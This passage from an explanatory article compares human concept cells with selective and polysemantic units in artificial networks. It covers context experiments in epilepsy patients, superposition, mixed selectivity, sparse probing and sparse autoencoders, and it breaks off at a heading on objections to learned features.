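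Baek and colleagues also found units that were selective for objects other than faces. In one comparison, 465 units preferred faces, 772 preferred horns and only seven preferred hands. When they tested 1,000 classes of object, they found selective units for 39. Images within these classes tended to produce activations that were similar to one another and different from those for other classes, often because the objects had a simple shape. *Invariance of object detection in untrained deep neural networks* applies a similar method to nine kinds of object, including beds, chairs and monitors.

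The effect of training on face-selective units depended on the images. After training on a set with added face images, the networks had fewer of these units than before, but the units were more selective, and a classifier that used them detected faces better. The units became less selective after training on images without recognisable faces, and also after training on the standard image set, which contains faces but has no label for them.

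Researchers have found similar results for numbers. *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network* (Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder, 2019) describes units tuned to the number of items in a picture, in a network trained only to recognise objects. *Visual Number Sense in Untrained Deep Neural Networks* (Gwangsu Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports such units in a network with no training. Kim and colleagues trace the tuning to combinations of units whose activation steadily rises or falls with the number of items.

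An invented example shows how this can work. Suppose one unit has an activation of $4 - n$ for $n$ dots, or zero if there are more than four. Another has an activation of $n - 4$, or zero if there are fewer than four. A third unit, with a weight of −1 from each of these and a constant of 4, is then most active for four dots and less active the further the number is from four. Random weights will sometimes produce an arrangement like this.

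Untrained number units differ from real neurons. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that the untrained units mostly preferred numbers at the extremes of the range, with a third preferring zero, while neurons cover the middle of the range more evenly. The untrained units' responses were also more variable than those of units in a trained network.

Selectivity for a shape, and even some invariance, can therefore arise without learning. But the written word "spider" looks nothing like a spider, so an untrained unit could respond to both only by coincidence. This makes the written name a particularly useful part of the test for a concept-like unit, because a consistent response to both depends on something the network or the patient has learned.

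### CLIP units and concept cells compared

CLIP's person and topic units are the closest of these candidates to concept cells, but they differ in several ways.

| | Concept cells | CLIP's person and topic units |
|---|---|---|
| Learning speed | a new association can appear after one or a few presentations | units form over a long training run on captioned images |
| Breadth of response | an average MTL neuron probably responds to 0.2% to 1% of familiar things | no comparable estimate; weak responses to many related things |
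| Associations | some reflect the patient's own life | reflect what appears together online, and sometimes spelling |
| Inputs tested | about 100 pictures in a session | potentially millions, though people label only a few hundred |

Concept cells and CLIP units differ most in how fast they learn. In the experiment by Ison and colleagues, one cell picked up a new association after a single joint presentation. CLIP's weights stay fixed after training, so its units cannot pick up new associations during use. OpenAI collected the training data in 2019, and Goh and colleagues suspect that data from 2016 would also have produced a unit for Hillary Clinton.

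Breadth of response is harder to compare. Concept cells seem to respond in a nearly all-or-none way, and most cells that respond to one person do not respond to that person's close associates. In contrast, the Trump unit's activation falls gradually from Trump to his colleagues and then to less closely connected people. Some of this difference may come from the methods, because the high thresholds in patient studies would hide weak responses to associates.

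Both kinds of association can link things that look very different, such as Mr. T and Dolph Lundgren or Trump and a red hat. But a patient can have a cell that responds to a relative or to a researcher they met the day before, while CLIP's units reflect public material and its prejudices. For example, one unit for immigration responds to Latin America. Some of CLIP's associations also seem to come from spelling, as in a unit that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Goh and colleagues avoid the term "concept neurons" for such units because they think people would over-interpret it. They compare the units to topics in a language model, where related words have similar representations.

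The larger number of inputs makes CLIP's units easier to test, but nobody in these studies gave them the test used for concept cells in 2005. A researcher could show CLIP several pictures of each of 14 people, along with their names, and compare each unit's AUC for each person with its AUCs for random sets of pictures. With 2,560 units, there would be about 36,000 combinations of a unit and a person, so at a 1% false-positive rate roughly 360 would pass by chance. The researcher would need a stricter cut-off, which is easy to use with a network because it can process any number of pictures.

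## Can a neuron be selective for a task or a context?

CLIP's image network processes every picture in the same way, so its units can't be selective for a task. A patient, however, can look at the same photograph of a friend while judging his age or while trying to remember where they last had dinner. Researchers have to keep the picture the same and change only the task or the setting to find out whether a neuron's response depends on either.

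### Separating the picture from its context

The simplest design uses two pictures and two questions. The patient answers "Is it a person?" and "Is it in colour?" about each picture, which makes four combinations. The table gives invented average spike counts for four neurons.

| Neuron | Anna, "person?" | Anna, "colour?" | Tower, "person?" | Tower, "colour?" | Effect of picture | Effect of question | Interaction |
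|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 8 | 2 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| F | 9 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| G | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The effect of the picture (its main effect) is the average count for Anna minus the average for the tower. The effect of the question is calculated in the same way. The interaction measures whether the question matters more for one picture than for the other:

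$I = (r_{Anna,person} - r_{Anna,colour}) - (r_{Tower,person} - r_{Tower,colour})$

Neuron D responds to Anna whatever the question, while Neuron E responds to the question regardless of the picture. Neuron F responds to both, and the two effects add up. Neuron G fires only for one combination of picture and question, which neuroscientists call conjunctive coding. It also shows both main effects, even though it doesn't respond to Anna or the question in general, so a researcher has to check the interaction before interpreting the main effects. An analysis of variance (ANOVA) tests whether the two main effects and the interaction are each larger than the variation between trials would produce.

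### Rats and monkeys

Hippocampal neurons in rats and monkeys often change their responses when the environment or the task changes, as Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues point out in *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses in the medial temporal lobe* (2025). A rat's place cell that fires in one corner of a room may fire somewhere else in a different room, or not at all. The task can matter even when the place stays the same. In a 2000 study by Emma Wood and colleagues, rats ran along the stem of a T-shaped maze and turned left and right on alternate trials. While the rats were on the stem, many neurons fired differently depending on which way the rat was about to turn. In monkeys, Edmund Rolls and colleagues found some hippocampal neurons that responded to a particular object in a particular place.

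Such neurons could help an animal keep similar memories apart. If different cells fire during two visits to the same place, the animal is less likely to confuse the visits. Researchers call this pattern separation.

### Two stories about one person

Rey and colleagues tested whether human neurons do the same. They recorded 737 units in the hippocampus and amygdala of nine patients, over 21 sessions. In each session they chose two people who had driven different units during screening, such as the actor Jackie Chan and the Argentine television host Diego Topa, and wrote two short stories about each. (In five sessions they used two places instead of two people.)

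Each story had four pictures, showing the time, the place, the person and the event. In most sessions, a computer voice read out a sentence for each picture. In one story, the narrator visits the Iguazu waterfalls, meets Jackie Chan and receives a compliment on a colourful shirt. After seeing all four stories, the patient saw only the picture for the time and had 12 seconds to recall the rest of the story. The team repeated this 10 to 15 times. The same picture of the person appeared in two stories, so a consistent difference in the response to it would have to come from the story.

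Thirty-three units responded more to one of the two people or places than to the other while the patient was learning the stories. One hippocampal unit fired about 25 spikes a second in response to Topa in both stories and did not respond to Chan. Only one of the 33 units also distinguished the two stories. At the team's 1% significance level, one such unit could easily occur by chance, and this unit did not distinguish the stories during recall.

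The team could analyse 22 of the 33 units during recall. Sixteen still distinguished the person or place, and none distinguished the story. The patients recalled the person without seeing the picture, which helps to answer the objection that the responses were the same because the picture was the same.

None of the other 704 units distinguished the stories during learning either. A 1% test alone would have produced about seven false positives. There were probably none because the team also required the response to have a clear start, well above the unit's baseline. A unit whose firing rose slightly throughout one story would not have met this requirement.

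To show that responses were the same, rather than just not significantly different, the team used an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out a difference larger than a chosen limit. At least 95% of the units without a significant difference passed. But the limit depends on the number of trials. With 15 trials per story and commonly used error rates, the team's formula gives a limit of about 1.1 standard deviations of the trial-to-trial variation. Many units could therefore pass the test even if the story had a moderate effect on their responses.

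The team also trained decoders on all the units in each session. A decoder that predicted the person or place was right 84% of the time, and one that predicted the story was right 46% of the time, where chance was 50%. The story result is less informative than it looks, because the decoder ignored which person the story was about, and the first story about Topa had no more in common with the first story about Chan than with the second story about Chan. A decoder that chose among all four stories is a better test, and it was right 39% of the time. It would have been right 42% of the time if it had identified the person 84% of the time and then chosen at random between that person's two stories, so there was no sign that it could distinguish between two stories about the same person.

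These results conflict with brain-imaging studies in which activity in the human hippocampus does depend on context. Rey and colleagues suggest that both can be true because imaging measures many thousands of neurons at once. If a patient remembers meeting a friend in a café and then in a park, the same cells respond to the friend both times, but different cells respond to the café and the park, so the total pattern changes even though no cell changes what it responds to.

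A 2015 study by Suthana and colleagues reported that neurons responded differently to similar pictures of the same person depending on whether the picture was a target or a decoy. Rey and colleagues object that the study did not compare the two responses statistically. They also acknowledge that their own patients already knew the people in the stories, so the cells might behave differently for unfamiliar people.

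### Responding to a strawberry because of a tie

A task, unlike a story, gives a patient a reason to do something different with a picture. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021), Bausch, Niediek and colleagues had 12 patients compare pictures. Each trial began with a question such as "Bigger?", "Like better?" or "Brighter?". The patient then saw two of four pictures, one after the other, and chose the one that best answered the question.

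The team recorded 2,512 neurons and classed 61 as concept neurons. These responded to exactly one of the four pictures, and more strongly to questions that named the thing in that picture than to questions that did not. One of them preferred a picture of a tie. When a strawberry followed the tie, this neuron also fired to the strawberry, but later than it fired to the tie. Of the 61 neurons, 33 responded in this way to pictures they did not otherwise prefer, with an average delay of about 400 milliseconds.

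The late response to the second picture disappeared in two control tasks, which showed that seeing the tie beforehand was not enough to produce it. In one task, patients saw the same kind of sequence but only counted the red crosses between the pictures. In the other, the question named a third thing, and patients compared both pictures with that. But when the question named the tie, about a quarter to a third of the concept neurons responded to both of the following pictures, neither of which showed a tie.

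The late responses also depended on the question. They were clear when patients had to think about what the pictures showed, for example which thing was bigger. When patients only had to judge which picture was brighter, the average late response was not significantly different from zero.

By the definition in the table, this is an interaction, because the response to the strawberry depends on the task. A simple explanation is that the neuron fires whenever the patient thinks of the tie, and the patient has to think of the tie again to compare it with the strawberry. The neuron's preferred concept stays the same, but the task changes which pictures can bring it to mind. Researchers who know only which picture is on the screen could mistake this for conjunctive coding, in which the neuron would represent the combination of strawberry and comparison.

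### Neurons that respond to the question

Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context*, used the comparison task to look for neurons that respond to the question itself. They recorded 3,109 neurons in 16 patients. Each patient completed 300 trials per session, so every picture appeared about 30 times with each of the five questions. The researchers ran an ANOVA on each neuron's firing while a picture was on the screen. At their significance level of 0.1%, chance alone would produce about three positive results for each effect.

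In the recordings, 597 neurons distinguished the pictures, 200 distinguished the questions, and 50 responded to the pictures differently depending on the question. One neuron fired to a biscuit whatever the question. Another fired to every picture when the question had been "Older?", although the question was no longer on the screen. A third fired to a train only when the patient had to judge brightness. The share of neurons that distinguished the questions was highest in the hippocampus (9.4%) and lowest in the amygdala (2.9%).

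These counts don't show that picture neurons are three times as common as question neurons. The team had chosen the pictures that morning because some of the neurons responded to them, but used a fixed set of questions. If they had chosen the questions in the same way, they might have found more question neurons.

Picture neurons were more likely than other neurons to distinguish the questions as well. Of the 597 picture neurons, 73 did so, whereas about 38 would have if the two properties were independent. In the hippocampus, 21% of the picture neurons also distinguished the questions, compared with 7% of the other neurons. Bausch and colleagues describe the two groups as largely separate because the remaining 524 picture neurons did not distinguish the questions. Most cells did carry only one kind of information, but groups this small would overlap little even if the two properties were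 independent.

The interactions were rare, and they were also weak across the whole set of neurons. The researchers measured how much of the variation in each neuron's firing each effect could explain, after setting the other effects aside. The average was 0.114 for the picture, 0.059 for the question and only 0.036 for their interaction. With shuffled labels the average was still 0.034, because random variation always fits some pattern slightly.

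The question neurons also responded similarly to different pictures. The team trained a decoder on question neurons pooled from all the sessions, and it identified the question 87% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. It was still right 76% of the time on pictures not used in training. With neurons from only a single session, accuracy was between 23% and 30%, depending on the question.

A neuron that fires after "Older?" might be responding to something other than the question, such as how hard the patient is concentrating. The patients' performance did not differ significantly between questions, which makes a simple effect of difficulty less likely. The neurons' firing also differed between questions before any picture appeared, so they were not just responding to the part of the picture the patient was examining. But each question requires a different kind of thinking, and the experiment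 cannot show whether a neuron responds to the question itself or to that thinking.

If separate neurons represent the picture and the question, the brain has to connect them for a patient to remember which picture went with which question. Bausch and colleagues found that when a picture neuron in the entorhinal cortex fired, a question neuron in the hippocampus tended to fire about 40 milliseconds later. This pattern was absent before the experiment and persisted afterwards, as it would if the task had strengthened a connection between the two neurons. The result needs repeating, because it comes from 40 pairs of neurons in four patients, was significant in only three of the six sessions, and did not appear in the several other pairs of regions the team examined.

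### Do the two studies agree?

Bausch and colleagues cite the story experiment as consistent with their own. The results of the two experiments are mostly similar for concept cells, but differ on whether other neurons in the same region respond to context. The table uses Rey and colleagues' criterion, which counts a neuron as affected by context if it had either a main effect of context or an interaction.

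| | Rey and colleagues (2025) | Bausch and colleagues (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What "context" means | which of two stories the person is in | which of five questions the patient must answer |
| Presentations of each picture in each context | 10 to 15 | about 30 |
| Units that distinguished the pictures | 33 of 737 | 597 of 3,109 |
| Of these, affected by context | 1 (3%) | 86 (14%) |
| Other units affected by context | 0 of 704 | 138 of 2,512 (5%) |

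Among the units that distinguished the pictures, the difference between the two studies is small. At the rate in the 2026 study, the story would have affected about five of the 33 units, rather than the one observed. The story experiment used half as many presentations or fewer, so it could have missed some affected units.

The bottom row is harder to reconcile. At the 2026 rate, about 39 of the 704 other units should have distinguished the stories, but none were detected. Some were probably missed because of the requirement for a clear response. The two kinds of context are also very different. Bausch and colleagues use the psychologist Alan Baddeley's distinction between independent context, which a person stores alongside a thing without treating the thing differently, and interactive context, which changes how the person processes the thing. In a story about Topa at Christmas, Christmas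 is mostly independent context, because Topa is the same person at any time of year. The questions "Bigger?" and "Like better?" are interactive context, because the patient has to retrieve different facts about the same biscuit to answer each one.

Neither study therefore shows how human neurons respond to context in general. A better comparison would record the same neurons while patients answer two different questions about a person within each of two stories. If the studies' results differ because they tested different kinds of context, many neurons should distinguish the questions and few should distinguish the stories.

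The contrast with rats is also less certain than it seems, because rats in these experiments move through real places, while the patients sit in a hospital bed, look at a laptop and imagine the waterfalls. Rey and colleagues speculate that human memory works on a different principle, which might help explain human cognitive abilities, but they say that measuring the difference would require comparable experiments on each species. The 50 neurons with an interaction in the 2026 study suggest that conjunctive coding exists in humans too, though it seems to be uncommon in this kind of task.

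### Words in context

The same word can mean different things in different sentences, so researchers can use language to change the context while keeping the stimulus fixed. *Pronouns reactivate conceptual representations in human hippocampal neurons*, by Dijksterhuis, Self and colleagues, uses pronouns this way. Technology Networks' *How Does Our Brain’s Memory System Process Pronouns?* describes a cell that responded to the film character Shrek. The cell also responded to "he" in a sentence about Shrek and Fiona having dinner, but not when "he" referred to Donald Trump.

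The cell's response to "he" depends on context, but its preference for Shrek stays the same, as the tie neuron's preference did when it fired to a strawberry. The researchers also used sentences in which "she" could refer to either of two women. Patients tended to take "she" to mean the woman whose cells had been more active at the start of the sentence. This correlation does not show that the cells' activity caused the choice.

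Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic contextualization in the human hippocampus*, studied ordinary speech. According to Al Bayan's *أدمغتنا تحلل رموز اللغة كما تفعل نماذج الذكاء الاصطناعي*, ten people with epilepsy listened to about 45 minutes of the podcast *The Moth Radio Hour*. The paper, published in November 2026, reports that the response of hippocampal neurons to a word reflects the words before it. The weighted sum that the group proposed in its 2025 preprint, *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, can be written as

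$r(\text{word in context}) \approx w_0\,r(\text{word}) + \sum_k w_k\,r(\text{context word } k)$

Here each $r$ is a list of the neurons' responses, and each $w$ is a weight, such as the weight of "river" in the response to "bank". Large language models have comparable weights, called attention weights, which determine how much each earlier word contributes to the model's representation of the current one. The researchers ran a language model on the same speech and found that its attention weights correlated with the weights they estimated from the neurons. The preprint also reports that neurons responded to a word's position within its clause.

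A weighted sum could arise partly because MTL neurons respond slowly. Some keep firing for about a second, by which time the speaker has moved on to the next word, so the recorded response to "bank" may include the end of the response to "river". The correlation with attention weights is better evidence that meaning has an effect, because those weights depend partly on how words are related. But they are also often higher for nearby words, so the strongest test would compare context words at the same distance from the target word.

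In the *Nature Neuroscience* study of word meaning, each word analysed drew a significant response from 37 of the 356 recorded neurons on average, according to TecnoAndroid's *Cervello come ChatGPT*. That is about 10%, compared with the roughly 0.5% that screening sessions suggest for familiar people and things. The two figures are based on different definitions of a response, and if this study used a 5% significance level, about 18 of the 37 would be expected by chance. Even so, the response patterns changed with the word's context, in a way that resembled the language models GPT-2 and BERT.

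This also happens outside the hippocampus. *Semantic encoding during language comprehension at single-cell resolution* reports that neurons in the left prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, responded selectively to particular word meanings. Their responses depended on a word's meaning in its sentence, not on its sound.

These findings conflict less with the story experiment than they first appear to, because in both cases the neurons' responses depend on what the word or picture means to the patient at that moment. The word "river" changes what "bank" means, but a Christmas setting does not change who Diego Topa is.

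### One network trained on 20 tasks

Artificial networks can also learn several tasks, and researchers can then record every unit during each one. Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single recurrent network on 20 tasks of the kind neuroscientists give to monkeys (*Task representations in neural networks trained to perform many cognitive tasks*, 2019). In one task, the network had to indicate the direction of a stimulus after a delay; in another, it had to indicate the opposite direction; and in others, it had to compare two stimuli or decide whether they matched. A separate input specified the task, so the researchers could present the same stimulus under different rules.

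They measured how much each unit was involved in a task by its task variance. For unit $i$ in task $A$, this is

$TV_i(A) = \left\langle \left[\,r_i(j,t) - \langle r_i(j,t) \rangle_j\,\right]^2 \right\rangle_{j,t}$

Here $r_i(j,t)$ is the unit's activation at time $t$ for stimulus $j$, and the angle brackets stand for averages. The formula subtracts the unit's average over all stimuli, squares the difference, and averages the result over stimuli and time. A unit has a high task variance if its activation during the task depends strongly on the stimulus.

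The invented neurons in the first table show what task variance measures. If the two tasks are "person?" and "colour?", Neuron D has a task variance of 9 in both. Neuron G has 9 in the "person?" task and 0 in the "colour?" task, so it counts as specialised for the first. Neuron E distinguishes the two tasks perfectly, but its task variance is 0 in both because it responds equally to Anna and the tower within each task. Task variance would therefore miss the purest question neurons that Bausch and colleagues found. It identifies units that process stimuli in one task and not in another, which is closer to an interaction between task and stimulus.

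Yang and colleagues grouped the network's units by their task variances across the 20 tasks and found about a dozen clusters. Some clusters were active across tasks that shared a requirement. One, for example, varied mainly in the tasks that required a response in the opposite direction. When the researchers silenced the units in this cluster, the network failed at those tasks, but its performance on the others hardly changed. The clusters therefore reflected a real division of labour in the network.

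The training did not require the network to form clusters, and whether they formed depended heavily on the fixed function that turns each unit's summed input into its activation. Networks whose units could not have negative activations formed clear clusters, while those whose units could have positive or negative activations showed much less clustering. When the network learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protected what it had already learned, more of its units took part in several tasks, as neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex do. A cluster in one trained network is therefore weak evidence that a brain, or even another network, would divide up the same tasks in the same way.

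### Language-selective units in language models

Some brain regions respond much more to language than to other things, and neuroscientists find them in each person with a short test called a localiser. The person reads sentences and lists of made-up words in a brain scanner, and the researchers select the parts of the brain that respond more to the sentences. Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues applied this test to 18 large language models in *The LLM Language Network*. They compared each unit's activations for the two kinds of text and selected the units with the largest differences.

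Silencing these units severely impaired the models on language tests, while silencing the same number of randomly chosen units did not. The selected units also predicted activity in the human language regions better than random units did. The team then used localisers for two other brain systems, one that responds to demanding problems and one that people use to think about what others believe. These results varied much more across models, and only some models had specialised units for these abilities.

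By itself, the localiser shows only that a unit prefers sentences to made-up words. It selects the highest-ranked units, so it would find "language units" in any model, which is why the comparison with random units matters. Sentences and lists of made-up words also differ in ways other than meaning and grammar. For example, a model splits made-up words into unusual fragments, so a unit that responds to common words might be selected even if it contributes nothing to understanding a sentence.

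Showing that a unit is specific to language is also harder in a model than in a person. Some people with severe damage to their language regions can still do arithmetic, but a language model receives arithmetic problems as text, so silencing units it needs for reading could impair its arithmetic too. The test also varies the input but not the task, because a model that predicts the next word does so for both kinds of text. It therefore finds units resembling Neuron D in the table, not Neuron E.

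In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* (2025), AlKhamissi and colleagues divided the layers of a language model into four modules and trained them to specialise in language, logic, social reasoning and knowledge of the world. Removing a module impaired the model on the corresponding tests. This shows that a language model can work with such a division, but because the researchers imposed it, the result is not evidence that ordinary models develop the same one.

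## Why do many units respond to several unrelated things?

A unit that meets the language localiser's criterion, responding more to sentences than to made-up words, can also respond strongly to something unrelated to language. Researchers call an artificial unit polysemantic if it responds to several apparently unrelated things, as some of CLIP's units do.

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a polysemantic unit in InceptionV1, an image network. The unit, 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When the researchers synthesised images that activate it, they saw whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, but no subtle feature, such as a common shape, that all of these shared.

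Such units make a network hard to understand. If a unit with five meanings connects to another unit with five meanings, the one weight between them is shared by 25 possible links, which a researcher cannot examine separately. Polysemantic units are common in language models. According to *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, a 2020 study by Geva and colleagues found that the units they examined in a small language model responded to an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns.

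### Three features in two units

The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units. A feature here is a property of the input that is useful to the network, such as the presence of a cat. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied superposition in very small networks that had to compress a list of features into a few units and then recover the list.

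Suppose a layer has two units and the useful features are cats, cars and clocks. With one unit per feature, the network would have to ignore one of the three. Instead, it can give each feature a direction, which is a list of the activations that the feature produces in the two units. If the three directions are equally far apart, they form an equilateral triangle:

- cat: (1, 0)
- car: (−0.5, 0.87)
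- clock: (−0.5, −0.87)

When several features are present, their activations add up. To recover feature $i$, the next layer multiplies the total activations $h$ by the feature's direction $W_i$, adds the products, and turns any negative result into zero:

$\hat{x}_i = \max(0,\; W_i \cdot h)$

The table shows the result when each feature is either absent (0) or present (1).

| Features present | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat, car, clock before removing negatives | Cat, car, clock recovered |
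|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 1 | 0 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The −0.5 values in the first row are interference. A cat changes the readings for cars and clocks because the directions overlap. When the cat appears alone, this is harmless because the last step removes negative values. When a cat and a car appear together, each halves the other's reading. When all three appear, the activations cancel out and the network gives the same output as it would for an empty picture.

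This is therefore a better way to store the features when they rarely occur together. If each is present in 5% of pictures, independently of the others, two or more are present in only 0.7%. The total squared error then averages about 0.004 per picture, compared with 0.05 if the network ignored clocks. If each feature is present in half of the pictures, the triangle's error is 0.56, slightly worse than the 0.50 from ignoring clocks.

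Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained their networks. When features were usually present, the networks stored only the most important ones. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them in overlapping directions. This depended on removing negative values, because otherwise storing more features than units is never worthwhile.

The team also defined how much of a unit each feature gets:

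$D_i = \dfrac{\|W_i\|^2}{\sum_j (\hat{W}_i \cdot W_j)^2}$

Here $\hat{W}_i$ is the feature's direction scaled to length 1. In the triangle, each feature gets 1/(1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or two-thirds of a unit. Networks with 400 features and 30 units also used other arrangements, such as pairs of opposite directions, which give each feature half a unit, and pentagons, which give each feature two-fifths of a unit.

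### From overlapping directions to polysemantic units

Both units in the triangle respond to more than one feature. But rotating all three feature directions by the same angle would change the activations without changing the output, so in this network it is meaningless to ask what one unit stands for. The question makes sense only when something treats the units separately, as the fixed function does when it is applied to each unit's sum.

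Elhage and colleagues therefore added such a function to the layer and trained networks with ten features and five units. Some units then responded to a single feature. As the features became rarer, more units became polysemantic, and both kinds could exist in the same network. Researchers see the same mix in large networks, where some units have one clear meaning and others have several.

The match does not prove that superposition causes polysemantic units in large networks. *Toy Models of Superposition* describes the triangles and pentagons as much less likely than superposition to carry over to such networks. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways that a unit could become polysemantic. For example, a layer with two units could store cats as (0.71, 0.71) and cars as (−0.71, 0.71). The second unit responds equally to both, but this is not superposition, because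 the layer stores only two features and their directions are at right angles, so they do not interfere. A single polysemantic unit is therefore not enough to demonstrate superposition, which requires finding more features in a layer than it has units.

Results from the small networks also suggest which things should share a unit. Features that never occurred together tended to interfere with each other, while features that often occurred together tended to get directions at right angles if there was room. The association account predicts roughly the opposite for concept cells, so the Mr. T cell's response to another *Rocky* actor does not look like a by-product of saving space.

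### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists have a different reason to expect neurons that respond to more than one thing. Rigotti, Barak and colleagues (2013), in *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks*, describe neurons in the prefrontal cortex whose firing depends on combinations of several aspects of a task. They argue that this "mixed selectivity" makes the neurons more useful to the cells that receive their signals.

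Suppose a monkey must press a lever when it sees a face or hears a tone, but not when both occur. This is the exclusive-or problem. One neuron fires only for the face and another only for the tone. A third neuron, the readout, multiplies each one's firing by a weight and responds if the sum exceeds a threshold. The readout must stay silent when neither occurs, so the threshold can't be below zero. It must respond to the face alone and to the tone alone, so each weight has to exceed the threshold. But then the sum of the two weights also exceeds the threshold, and the readout responds when both occur, so no choice of weights solves the problem.

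Now add a neuron that fires only when the face and the tone occur together. If $f$, $t$ and $m$ are the firing of the three neurons (each 0 or 1), the readout can use

$s = f + t - 2m$

This is 1 for the face or the tone alone and 0 for neither or both, so a threshold of 0.5 works. The new neuron has to combine the two nonlinearly, as Neuron G did in the earlier table of pictures and questions. A neuron like F, which only adds the two effects, would not help because the readout can already add them. Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) argue more generally that if neurons are highly specialised, such a readout cannot produce many of the responses that depend on several variables.

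Johnston, Palmer and Freedman (2020) argue in *Nonlinear mixed selectivity supports reliable neural computation* that mixed selectivity may also protect against noise. Suppose the brain can use ten spikes to represent each combination of picture and sound. If separate neurons represent pictures and sounds, the active picture neuron and the active sound neuron fire five spikes each, and switching a tone off moves five spikes from one neuron to another. If each combination has its own neuron, switching the tone off moves all ten, so random variation is less likely to hide the change. The disadvantage is that training a readout to detect the tone with one picture doesn't help it detect the tone with another, because different neurons fire.

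Mixed selectivity and polysemanticity are not quite the same, although *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the first as neuroscience's name for the second. The neuron that responds only to the face and tone together is more selective than the neurons for each alone. *Using fMRI to examine nonlinear mixed selectivity tuning to task and category* describes a grandmother cell as a form of nonlinear mixed selectivity, since it could respond to "female", "actress" and "blonde-haired" together but to none of them separately. The polysemantic cat-and-car unit, by contrast, responds to either thing alone.

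It is also unclear how much the brain relies on nonlinear mixing. Johnston and colleagues say that neurons in many areas almost always show some of it, but *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity* reports only a limited amount in one prefrontal and one parietal area of the cortex. Bausch and colleagues found it to be rare in the human MTL.

### The superposition catastrophe

Jeffrey Bowers and his colleagues identified an opposing pressure towards selective units, which arises when a network has to represent several things at once. Suppose a network has three units that can only be on or off. Anna turns on units 1 and 2, Ben turns on units 2 and 3, and Clara turns on units 1 and 3. Each person has a distinct pattern, so the network can represent any one of them. But if it has to represent two people at once, any two of them turn on all three units, and the pattern doesn't show which two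 they are. Having a separate unit for each person removes the ambiguity.

This ambiguity is called the "superposition catastrophe". In *Neural networks learn highly selective representations in order to overcome the superposition catastrophe* (2014), Bowers, Vankov and colleagues trained a recurrent network to hold several words at once, and it developed highly selective units. In a University of Bristol news release, Bowers suggests that the cortex may learn selective codes for the same reason, to support short-term memory. The simulation shows that the need to hold several items at once can produce selective units, but not that it produced the ones in the brain. Concept cells could instead be selective to keep long-term memories from interfering with each other.

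Bowers's superposition catastrophe is the ambiguity that arises when several patterns are active together, whereas superposition in machine learning means that a network stores more features than it has units. The example with Anna, Ben and Clara has three people and three units, so it doesn't involve superposition in the machine-learning sense, yet two people at once are ambiguous. The triangle of cats, cars and clocks does store more features than it has units, and it works perfectly as long as the features appear one at a time.

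Both arguments imply that units should be more selective when many things are active at once, because overlapping patterns then cause errors, which justifies the extra space that separate units take up. Things that are rarely active together can share units with less risk of error. We would therefore expect a network that must hold several words at once to have more selective units than one that classifies a single object per picture.

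### Looking at small groups of units

If features are directions across several units, a researcher who examines one unit at a time may miss them. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) tested this in language models with sparse probing. A probe is a simple program trained to tell from a layer's activations whether the input has some property, such as being in French. A sparse probe is limited to a few units. If one unit predicts the property as well as a large group, the network may have a dedicated unit for it. If accuracy keeps rising as the probe uses more units, the information is probably spread over them.

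Many units in the Pythia family of models are polysemantic, but small groups of them can together identify a property cleanly. For example, one unit might be active for both French text and computer code, and another for French text and recipes. If both are active, French text is the most likely explanation.

However, a probe can succeed with a unit that represents something else. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, looked for units that detect each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The best units had a nearly perfect average AUC of 0.988, but the text that activated each unit most almost never contained the phrase. As with AlexNet's butterfly unit, the target is so rare that even a very small share of the other inputs can outnumber it.

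### Sparse autoencoder features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover the features themselves. They rebuild a layer's activations from a list of components that is much longer than the list of units, but only a few of these components are active at a time. For a list of activations $x$, the components $f$ and the rebuilt activations $\hat{x}$ are

$f = g\left(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc}\right), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{pre}$

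Here $g$ is a fixed function, such as the one that removes negative values, and the $W$ and $b$ terms are numbers learned in training. As *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains, a common way to keep most components inactive is to penalise the sum of their sizes. Training then minimises

$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$

A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer components active but makes the rebuilt activations less accurate. In the triangle example, an autoencoder with three components could learn the directions for cats, cars and clocks from the two units' activations. Each component would then respond to only one of the three, although neither unit does.

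Some evidence suggests that this works in language models. Shabalin and Piotrowski cite 2025 comparisons by Paulo and colleagues, in which sparse autoencoder features scored as more interpretable than units. They also tested transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input instead of rebuilding one set of activations. When they repeated the two-word test with transcoder features, they found that for 75.6% of the phrases, the text that most strongly activated the best feature contained the phrase. With units, this was true for almost none of the phrases.

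The clearest example is a prompt asking for a translation of the Russian word for "red". In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model, the prompt activated three polysemantic units and no dedicated unit for red. A transcoder combined small groups of units into features that responded to red alone. When such a feature was active, the units' activations formed a cluster separate from their responses to unrelated things.

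### Objections to learned features

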